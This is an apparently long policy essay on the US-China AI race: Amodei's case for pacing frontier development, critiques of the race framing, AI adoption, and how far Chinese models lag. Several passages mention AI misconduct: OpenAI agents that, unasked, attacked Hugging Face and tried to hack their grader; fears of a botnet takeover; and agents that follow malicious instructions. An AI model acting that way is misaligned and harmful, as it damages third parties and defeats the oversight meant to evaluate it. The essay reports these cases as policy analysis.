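In January 2025 Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, made a similar case to the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They forecast that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They wrote that China was trying to catch up, so the United States needed both active development and strong export controls.

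Two weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had followed DeepSeek for more than a year and thought it was probably the most capable Chinese developer. In his view, the change was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier. The day after Trump's inauguration that month, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data for training AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. Transformer reports that Wang used it to tell the president America must win "the AI War" and linked to a letter about the risk of falling behind.

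In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race". Daniel Remler, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes its measures on China in *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI. The plan called on the government to evaluate the security risks of frontier Chinese models, enforce chip export controls more strictly, align protections with allies and prepare for AI incidents. Remler complains that little of this happened quickly. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late.

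This is an odd record for a government that believes it is in a close race. In the 1950s the United States built a spy plane and then a satellite to find out what weapons the Soviet Union had, whereas the Commerce Department could download most of the Chinese models it needed to test.

People who think the American lead is small disagree about what to do with it. Jones's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (2025) reports that David Sacks, for whom "every month counts", accused Anthropic, which had pushed for safety regulation, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. Yet an Anthropic spokesperson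 had told Jones that the company and the president agreed that winning the race was important.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) want democracies to outcompete authoritarian suppliers of AI without speeding up the overall buildout of AI infrastructure. They call for a "shift in relative progress" that keeps the centre of gravity in the democratic world. Belfield's warning about sprints hardly applies to this version of the case, because the aim is to hold a larger share of computing power rather than to reach AGI sooner.

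In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks worried publicly that China was eroding the American lead, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. On 8 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if the Chinese "were to pull away from us on AI", "then nothing else would matter", and that America's large defence budget would not protect it, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

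### Amodei's argument

Amodei's own essay appeared four days later. He wanted American companies to slow down, so he had less reason than most to exaggerate an obstacle to doing so, although limits on Chinese competitors would also benefit his company.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also cites an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

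His next premise is that extra time has become useful. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

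Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", and he gives two reasons in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). The first is that projects associated with the CCP would run the safety risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second is that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

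Suppose that American laboratories working at full speed would reach some dangerous level of capability in *T* months, and that Chinese developers on their present course would reach it *L* months later, where *L* is the lead. If pacing delays the Americans by *d* months, they arrive at *T* + *d* and the Chinese at *T* + *L*, so the Americans arrive first only if *d* is smaller than *L*. This holds whether they stop completely for a while or work at half speed for longer. A lead of about six and a half months therefore allows a delay of at most about six and a half months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

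He has two ways to find the rest. One is to lengthen the lead. As Kumari (2026) summarizes in *AI slow down*, he would restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protect the weights of American models from theft. He believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. His colleague Chhabra (2025) made the same case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calling access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let the CCP close the gap. Anthropic has described the democracies as holding a substantial lead in compute, which they mainly need to avoid squandering. So the company thinks the lead in models is narrow and the lead in compute is wide, and the two views are compatible. But he fears a dangerous swarm within twelve months, and the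 lead may not widen enough by then.

The other way is an agreement with Beijing. Amodei thinks a deal must either allow strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would not give one side an existential military advantage. Kumari lists the possibilities he sees, from a ban on certain dangerous uses, to testing for acute risks and a global standards body, to limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He considers a broad agreement to slow AI much harder, because the incentive to defect could be enormous.

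Beijing criticised the essay rather than taking it as an invitation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described the essay as "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to KPBS. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, blamed the wording in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He argued that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger, and that such language also makes Western publics less willing to cooperate. He suggested starting from what both sides stand to lose, as in the Cold War strategic arms talks, which Amodei had mentioned. His advice about tone is sensible, though the tone did not prevent all cooperation. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the White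 House for steps towards an incident hotline with China, although a hotline does not commit either country to slow down.

### Does the lead set the limit?

Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed while American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind a leader, because they distil American models and copy methods that others have already discovered. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. In the algebra above, *L* would grow as *d* grew, so American companies could slow down by more than their present lead without falling behind. The article concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would lose them a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. If this is right, Amodei has the right kind of rule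 but sets the limit too low.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, accepts that the American lead is short. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". He concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. Amodei rejects this conclusion. In Lifland's view, the United States should resume research only if negotiation fails and the CCP seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei's rule is close to this fallback plan.

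Lifland also estimates how much delay one of Amodei's proposals would cause. In November Amodei suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland's group modelled the rule as if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, but both delays are shorter than most estimates of the lead, so the proposal passes Amodei's own test. Officials who cite China against a rule of this size would have to explain why a two-month delay is too long.

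### What harm would a Chinese lead do?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on teaching and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He wants the United States to keep enough military and economic strength to deter an attack. But he objects to the step from a Chinese lead to domination, which he calls "an incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating. Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also need minerals, components, energy and trained units, which a better benchmark score does not supply.

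He allows that a lead could matter. He imagines China with a system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems cannot detect, counter or recover from the attack. That would be a serious advantage because of a specific difference in what each side could do to the other. He would ask whether a lead is large enough to defeat countermeasures, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether it would survive the next model release.

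Amodei's agreement with Bessent shows why the size of the lead needs stating. Bessent spoke of China pulling away, which suggests a large and growing advantage. Amodei's phrase "Chinese lead" on its face includes even an advantage of a few weeks.

Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, then assuming when he turns to China that the same systems will obey their governments. This criticism applies to the second of Amodei's two reasons, which concerns military domination, but not to the first, that Chinese projects would risk losing control. The first reason, however, depends on American companies being much more careful than Chinese ones, and Amodei had just described a swarm of American agents attacking a company, and similar though less severe incidents at Anthropic. He would need to show that a Chinese leader would be substantially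 worse.

Bauschard adds that a large American lead could be dangerous too. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. To China, he writes, an overwhelming American lead could look like "a closing window". Amodei's plan to widen the lead over three to five years carries this risk, since a rival that expects to fall further behind has a reason to act early. In November Amodei restated his premise that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", without answering Bauschard's questions about the lead's size and duration.

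### Danger without a lead

Remler gets around those questions by arguing that the United States should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not by how far it trails. He writes that a Chinese system that can run an autonomous cyber campaign threatens American security "regardless of whether an American system is better". He thinks policy built on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He also thinks Western researchers have focused on American models and given Chinese developers "a free pass".

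He assesses seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. He sorts the dangers into military and cyber threats, threats to what people read and believe, and threats to industry. Some would come from the Chinese state using the models directly, and others from the spread of cheap models that anyone can download, even if the Chinese government did nothing. He reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. This puts their users at risk, and the American lead does not reduce that risk.

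The Cold War gives his approach some support. The Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but the few it had in 1961, and its bombers that could reach North America, could still have killed millions of people. An American official who knew only that the Soviets were behind would have known too little to plan a defence.

Remler's case is weaker on China's intentions. He points out that the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organization and citizen to support intelligence work, and that Xi Jinping calls technology "the main arena of international competition". The 15th Five-Year Plan lists AI first among frontier technologies. From this he infers that any Chinese company "can function as an instrument of state power". The law is good evidence that the party could make a company cooperate, but much weaker evidence of what the party will ask for, and Remler concedes that practical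 friction slows military use. In 1960, Air Force intelligence similarly inferred what force the Soviets must be building from the nature of their system. Remler differs in that he also examines the AI models, and his findings about their abilities and flaws do not depend on his view of the party.

Remler's argument also gives little support to a sprint. If a Chinese model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a better American model reduces the danger only if someone uses it for defence. None of his six main recommendations is to build American AI faster. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, the Energy Department to run classified tests, and the State Department to hold monthly meetings with allies. Officials could do all of this while American companies slowed down.

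### Why they reject the comparison

In 1957 American analysts had to estimate a Soviet missile force they had not seen. Today anyone with the hardware can download and run GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026. Remler reports that it scored just behind leading American models on popular coding benchmarks. This refutes the crudest form of the comparison, in which hawks fear something that does not exist. It does not answer Lovely, because no test of a model can show whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI. It does not answer Qian either. She relies on test results herself, but her dispute is about what would happen during a slowdown, which tests of current models cannot show.

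People who think the race is real also point out that they usually describe the United States as narrowly ahead, whereas the missile gap was a belief that it was behind or soon would be. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the alarming numbers of 1957 were forecasts, and so is the claim that the United States could soon lose its lead.

But the evidence for the forecast is better this time. The analysts of 1957 projected mainly from Soviet industrial capacity, whereas someone forecasting Chinese AI can look at released models that have followed American ones by months. Contrary to critics who call the fear baseless, this record supports predicting that Chinese models will keep following closely. Predicting that China would overtake the United States and then pull away goes beyond the record, because a developer that is good at following may slow down once it has nobody to follow.

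Their remaining reply is that a country can lose a short lead in AI even if its rival never starts a crash programme, since Chinese companies are already competing for customers. This reply applies to Belfield's argument, and it makes Lovely's doubts about a Chinese AGI project less reassuring than they first seem. It does not answer the argument that fear makes both sides take more risks.

The argument also creates a problem for the people who use it, because if the United States can lose its lead through ordinary competition, it can regain the lead the same way. Bauschard imagines an American company releasing the best model in September and a Chinese company releasing a better one in October. That would be a catastrophe only if something made the October lead permanent, or decisive while it lasted. Aschenbrenner's answer was superintelligence. AI that builds its own successors, which Amodei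 fears, could be another, since a leader whose models improved themselves might pull away before anyone caught up.

In the 1950s, analysts calculated, at least roughly, how many missiles it would take to destroy the American bombers on the ground. Amodei gives no equivalent estimate in the passage where he says that China could dominate democracies militarily, so a reader cannot tell whether a Chinese lead of one month, six months or two years would be enough.

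## The case that Washington is measuring the wrong contest

Some writers accept that the United States and China are rivals but think no lead in models would settle the rivalry, because the first country to build AGI would not win anything lasting. They argue that Washington should look at how widely each country uses AI, instead of judging the rivalry by each country's best models as it does now.

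An article in Foreign Policy in October 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian, opens with the Air Force's 1957 forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960. Belfield and Vagle use the missile gap to suggest that Americans overrate their rival. This article argues that Washington is roughly right about the size of its lead, since the best Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, but is measuring the wrong thing, while Beijing tracks how far AI has spread through its own economy and abroad. The article treats this as a more fundamental error than the one in the 1950s. Better photographs corrected the missile count, but officials would not learn who uses AI models by testing the models better.

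The idea predates this dispute. Foreign Policy's *Who's Winning the AI Race?* (2023) quoted Paul Scharre of CNAS, who thought the Industrial Revolution was a better guide than the space race because countries then won or lost by how fast they industrialized. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has the most developed theory of this kind. According to Good Authority's summary, his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* uses British, American, German and Japanese history to argue that a country's power depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it widely.

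### No finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the most direct attack on the idea of a race in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for Lawfare. They point out that the space race ended when Americans planted a flag on the Moon. Competition in military AI has no such moment, because each side keeps adding capabilities and copying the other's. They think a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If that is what officials mean by winning, they should say so in public.

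Arbel and Tokson's main evidence that leads don't last is how fast knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when America speeds up, China speeds up too. They admit that American leads in stealth aircraft and Western leads in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that nobody can simply write down. The chipmaking machines are a larger exception than they allow, since frontier AI runs on chips that those machines make.

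A lead could also last if AI began to improve itself. If a leader's models doubled in capability every three months and a rival started the same process six months later, the leader would stay two doublings ahead, or four times as capable, for as long as both kept up that pace. If returns diminished, the ratio would shrink towards one and the rival would in effect catch up. If each generation arrived faster than the last, the ratio would grow.

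Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, which are normal in technology, and expect hardware and electricity to become the bottleneck. They may be right, but one of their supporting facts is very probably wrong. They write that in 2024 China added more generating capacity than the entire US grid has, roughly 1,300 gigawatts. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts China's additions since 2020 at nearly 2,000 gigawatts, so for both figures to be right, about two-thirds of that capacity would have had to come in 2024 alone.

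The case for watching diffusion depends heavily on whether being first to automate AI research is decisive. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a view common in San Francisco and Washington that whoever gets there first wins, which would make China's robots, open models and deployment plans largely irrelevant. Arbel and Tokson answer that deploying superintelligence before anyone can align it with human interests would be "collective suicide with extra steps". That is an argument against racing, but it does not show that the first country to succeed would gain nothing. Aschenbrenner could accept the danger and still want America to get there first.

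In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society gives a more practical reason to doubt that being first is decisive. He notes that the American military can take more than twelve months to certify a model for classified work. He cites reports that the military used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan recent operations against Iran. Armed forces fight with the models they have approved and trained people to use, so a lead of a few months at the frontier may never reach them.

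This is a good argument about planning and logistics, but it works less well for hacking, where a few people with a capable model can do damage without retraining an army. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone deploying them for that purpose.

Graylin compares the contest to a stag hunt from game theory instead of a race. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and it feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone, which feeds him for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases hares gets nothing, so each should hunt the stag only if he expects the other to join him. Graylin thinks the United States is hunting the stag, superintelligence, alone while China collects hares, by which he means AI in factories, hospitals and schools. He wants both countries to hunt hares first and later hunt the stag together.

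The stag hunt analogy assumes that no country can build superintelligence alone, which is the point in dispute. It fits better if the stag is *safe* superintelligence, since one country's caution may achieve little if the other is careless.

### Five races

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND describe five AI races instead of one in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first and a far more precarious position in the others.

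| Race | The American problem, according to Kahl and Mitre | Their main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate, including the race to AGI | A fragile lead of months | Supply computing power and energy, enforce chip controls, secure the laboratories |
| To bring AI into national security agencies | Slow purchasing and no early access to new models | Develop tools jointly with AI companies |
| To bring AI into the economy | Strong in software, behind China in manufacturing | Tax credits for industrial AI, retraining for displaced workers |
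| To build the world's AI infrastructure | Investment goes to wealthy partners and neglects poorer countries | Government-backed finance for projects abroad |
| To the bottom, which both should avoid | Both sides are tempted to cut corners on safety | Crisis simulations, narrow cooperation with China |

The list is more useful than a single ranking because officials can use it to see which race a policy would help. Chip controls bear mainly on the first race and do little to help a hospital in Ohio use AI. Taking this view doesn't mean ignoring the frontier, since Kahl and Mitre would protect the American lead there too.

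They quote David Sacks, the official for whom "every month counts", defining victory as 80 per cent of the world using American technology, which is a measure of diffusion. The AI Action Plan similarly refers to having "the largest AI ecosystem". Washington may neglect adoption in practice, but the claim that it cares only about reaching AGI first is too simple.

### What AI Plus counts

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, ten years after a similar plan called Internet Plus. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* describes the plan as directing AI towards scientific research, manufacturing, consumer products, public services and government. According to the October article in Foreign Policy, Beijing hopes it will raise industrial productivity, offset the effects of an ageing population and spread Chinese technical standards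 abroad.

The plan is best known for two targets. The Korean article OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* gives them as a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030 for "new-generation" smart terminals and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. China is to become a fully AI-based economy and society by 2035.

Unlike the 1957 estimate of 500 missiles, the 70 per cent target has no clear unit, and could mean a share of people, households, companies or devices sold. Terminals are devices such as phones, and if a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get most of the way there as people replace old phones. If the target means agents doing real work in most companies, it is extremely ambitious.

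Industry figures do not settle the matter. The research firm IDC estimated that almost half of Chinese industrial companies had adopted specialized models or agents by mid-2025. Baidu, which sells AI services, says that 81 per cent of Chinese companies already use agents in their core production and management. By that figure China would already have passed the State Council's 2027 target, but Baidu and the State Council are probably counting different things.

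Some of the underlying activity is concrete but modest. A company in Guangdong saves a little more than $140,000 a year with a quality-control model trained on images from its smart cameras. In January Beijing announced that by 2027 it would create 1,000 industrial agents, 500 uses for them and 1,000 model companies. These are production targets for officials and don't measure whether the agents will be any good.

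### Who uses AI more

In November 2026 Foreign Affairs published an article, which Minval also ran in Russian, arguing that the United States leads in AI adoption too. It rejects the claim by Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, that China is many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. Its evidence mostly concerns the systems a company needs before it can use AI well.

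American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. A 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries ranked the United States 17th and put China in the bottom half. These gaps matter because small businesses usually get AI as a feature of software they already rent and rarely set up a model themselves.

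After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, international media reported that Chinese hospitals and local governments were rapidly adopting its models. A few months later, analysts found that adoption was shallow and slow. Many institutions had bought a stand-alone machine with the model on it but had not connected it to their other systems. Small hospitals often had no information system to collect the data the model needed, and many rural ones kept patient records on paper. In the United States, 95 per cent of doctors use electronic records, which has made it easier for hospitals to use AI for treatment advice, risk prediction and billing.

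The figures on universities also favor the United States. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many joint university-company AI papers as Chinese researchers did. In 2023 and 2024, 150 American universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 38 Chinese universities.

This is good evidence that China finds it harder to absorb AI, but only indirect evidence of how much AI each country uses. A doctor with electronic records may not use AI at all. The joint-paper figures and the cloud index predate ChatGPT. The software market figures measure spending, so they understate use in a country where software is cheap or companies write their own.

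The evidence for China has a similar weakness. Chinese companies installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and China made 12,800 humanoid robots, about 90 per cent of the world total. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements without a modern AI model. They may run on such models one day, but that is a forecast based on industrial capacity, as the missile estimates were. Public attitudes probably favour faster adoption in China, where 84 per cent of people in a Stanford survey were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. However, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) identifies a pressure against faster adoption, because replacing jobs with AI is politically sensitive when about 320 million Chinese people work in the gig economy without proper social protection.

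Figures on use of the models themselves depend on what one counts. An April 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that China is probably ahead in diffusion, citing 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Graylin gives the same figures in almost the same words, so the two pieces are hardly independent support. 80,000 Hours gives Doubao about 380 million monthly users, but ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. It also reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

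China's strongest numbers are for use by software developers. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers send work to many companies' models, seven of the nine most popular models in mid-September 2026 were Chinese. In the week to 12 October, DeepSeek handled 35.1 per cent of the text that the top 20 models processed there. American models still led in spending, and many large customers buy directly from American companies, so OpenRouter does not show the whole market. But Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that developers have built roughly 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face from Chinese ones. China is clearly ahead among people who want a cheap model they can modify.

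The October article is most convincing on the safety problem this spread creates. Anthropic could suspend worldwide access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because both run on servers it controls. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. After their release, developers downloaded the model more than 1.4 million times, and within days one of them posted a version with its safeguards removed. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, regardless of which country has adopted more AI.

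### Is the diffusion gap another missile gap?

If the Foreign Affairs article is right, some critics who accuse Washington of repeating the missile gap are themselves claiming a false gap. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) claims that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI. The Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) opens with a brain-inspired supercomputer and robots that race half marathons, and warns that America could lose to a country that spreads its technology cheaply.

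The reasoning often resembles that of the 1950s. Rudd cited AI Plus itself as evidence of China's advantage, though a plan shows what a government wants, not what its companies have done. Reports of DeepSeek in hospitals treated a purchase as a working system, much as American analysts inferred large-scale production from a fly-past in Moscow. Ding believes diffusion is decisive, but in an interview in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he called the belief that China would soon overtake the United States in AI an illusion.

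The charge applies more to some of those who stress diffusion than to others. Kahl and Mitre say that China leads in factories and American companies lead in software, which fits most of the evidence on both sides. The claim that Chinese open models are popular with developers is based on usage counts, but the claim that China leads in adoption overall is weak.

No satellite could settle that claim, because diffusion has no agreed unit. Researchers could ask comparable companies in both countries which tasks they give to AI, how often, and what they gain from it. None of the figures either side relies on measures this. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* warns that contrasting an America at the frontier with a China that deploys AI captures a real difference but hides harder questions, such as how well each country can absorb the technology. Until someone answers them, "diffusion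 gap" is a poor basis for national alarm, although Washington still has good reasons to help American hospitals and factories use AI well.

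## How far behind Chinese models are, and how well this is known

Most estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI are in months. To calculate the gap, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score on a test, finds the date when an American model first reached that score, and subtracts that date from the Chinese model's release date. Averaging over several models makes the estimate less sensitive to any one release.

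Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, estimates the gap using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long it has been since the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. It averages these gaps over days instead of models, so a long wait for the next Chinese release counts more than a short one.

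In data up to December 2025, Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months. The longest lag was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first beat it in May 2024. The shortest was four months.

### A worked example

In mid-November 2025 the best Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored about 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on 16 April, with 146.8, so the lag on 17 November was seven months.

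There is also a shortcut, which many commentators use because it needs only today's scores:

lag in months = 12 × (best American score − best Chinese score) ÷ points the frontier gains per year

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At a rounded rate of 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, a five-point deficit equals a lag of four months, and each point of error in either score changes the estimated lag by 0.8 months.

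On 17 November, the best American model Epoch had scored was GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3. The deficit was five points, so the shortcut gives a lag of four months, although counting dates gives seven. The next day, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0. This raised the deficit to 8.7 points and the shortcut's estimate to seven months, without any change in China. The four-month estimate was based on comparing Alibaba with an American frontier that had barely moved since August, so it left out progress that Google had made but not yet released.

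When the lag is measured by dates, it is smallest just after a Chinese release and then grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out. Alibaba had already reached 145.3 in July with another model, and the lag grew by nearly four months between then and mid-November simply because no Chinese company released anything better.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out another choice analysts must make. Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst can match the Chinese model to the American one just above or just below it, which biases the lag one way or the other, or fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and compare those, as he prefers. The choice hardly matters for Qwen3-Max, because Google had released a model that scored just below it about two weeks before o3, but it matters a lot when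 American releases are far apart.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Qwen3-Max a range of 139.8 to 153.2, which is equivalent to nearly eleven months of frontier progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost the same, and its much narrower range of 142.8 to 147.0 still covers more than three months. These ranges are too wide to support an estimate of a single model's lag to the nearest month. Averages over years are more reliable, but they describe past lags.

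### What the testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method treats models like students taking an exam, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight, and then looks for the American model with the same ability.

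DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On this scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

DeepSeek's own results looked much better. On the benchmarks it chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old. These results are the closest support for some commentators' claim that China is two or three months behind. But CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. DeepSeek didn't claim so small a gap either. The Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the company's technical paper puts V4 about three to six months behind the best models.

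Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about equal at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, but only on hacking. The two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were both Chinese. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for a data analyst with little security training to work for an expert. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

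AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concludes that open models are four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used other people's data, had put open models four to eight months behind in general.

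Epoch AI tracks open-weight models separately. In October 2025 it estimated that they were three months behind the best models on average, or about seven ECI points. In May 2026 it estimated that they had been four months behind since January, or eight points.

### The Kimi K3 episode

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made the claim in its headline. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce summarized in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Some test results supported these claims. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely quoted ranking. It also came first in a test where people judge the look and feel of web pages, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's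 Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But the same article reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, when the best American models were solving close to 90 per cent.

A week after the release, the British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers warned that their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 was less certain than for other models because it came from this one test.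 They did not give a lag in months.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind and guessed six. He noted that its unofficial ECI score was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. The release was therefore about what a forecaster would have expected from China in July 2026, although some had described it as resetting the race. By mid-September, The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking, behind new models from four American companies.

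The most recent figures suggest a wider gap. In late 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gave the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 points on the same index and the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, 65. It also cited an Epoch report that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article's own estimate of nine months is a projection that assumes stricter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation will hold Chinese companies back. In September, Tom's Hardware had reported a Mozilla estimate of four months in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

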